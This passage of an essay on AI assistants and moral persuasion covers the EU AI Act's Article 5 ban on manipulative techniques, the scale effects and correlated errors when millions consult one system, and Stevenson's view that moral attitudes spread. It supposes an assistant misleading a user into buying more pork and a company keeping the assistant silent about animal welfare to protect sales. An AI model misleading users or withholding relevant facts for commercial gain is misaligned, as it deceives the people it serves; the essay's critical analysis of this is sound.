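European law avoids most of this by focusing on harm. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, these bans apply only to practices that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. None of the five replies would normally qualify, since at worst Ana gives up a food she likes. The Act also counts only harm to people, so if an assistant misled her into buying more pork, the harm to the sows would not put it in breach of Article 5.

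### The same argument in a million kitchens

A slanted argument from Ana's friend affects one household, but an AI company can give the same argument to a large part of the population. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put ChatGPT's users at 700 million a week in February 2026. An argument that persuaded one in a hundred of them to give up pork would change the diets of seven million people.

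Relying on a single AI system can also cause many people to make the same mistake. Suppose a million people each ask an adviser whether some act is wrong, and every adviser has a 30% chance of giving the wrong answer. If they all ask different advisers, whose errors are independent, the number who get the wrong answer will almost certainly be within 2,000 of 300,000. If they all ask one system and it tells everyone the same thing, the expected number is still 300,000, but either everyone gets the wrong answer or nobody does. People with different advisers will also find that they disagree, which gives them a reason to think again, while people with the same adviser will agree and may mistake this for confirmation.

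Stevenson thought that moral judgements "propagate themselves", because one person's approval encourages another's. He used this to explain why attitudes are more alike within a community than between distant communities, whose members seldom influence each other. A single assistant that gives the same verdict in every community could gradually remove those differences, including any that would have helped people notice a mistake.

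A fair argument with its counterargument carries less of this risk than a verdict, because people can weigh the two differently and still disagree. But any weakness in the system's version of the argument would still reach everyone who read it. The company could vary the arguments or link to people who argue each side in their own words.

Silence also has effects on this scale. An assistant that puts pork on millions of menus and never mentions the sows helps keep pork an ordinary choice, and many of its users will have thought as little about where pork comes from as Ana had before her three messages. Nobody would call that manipulation if the company had never considered the matter. But if the company kept quiet because mentioning sows reduced grocery sales, the silence would also be hidden influence.
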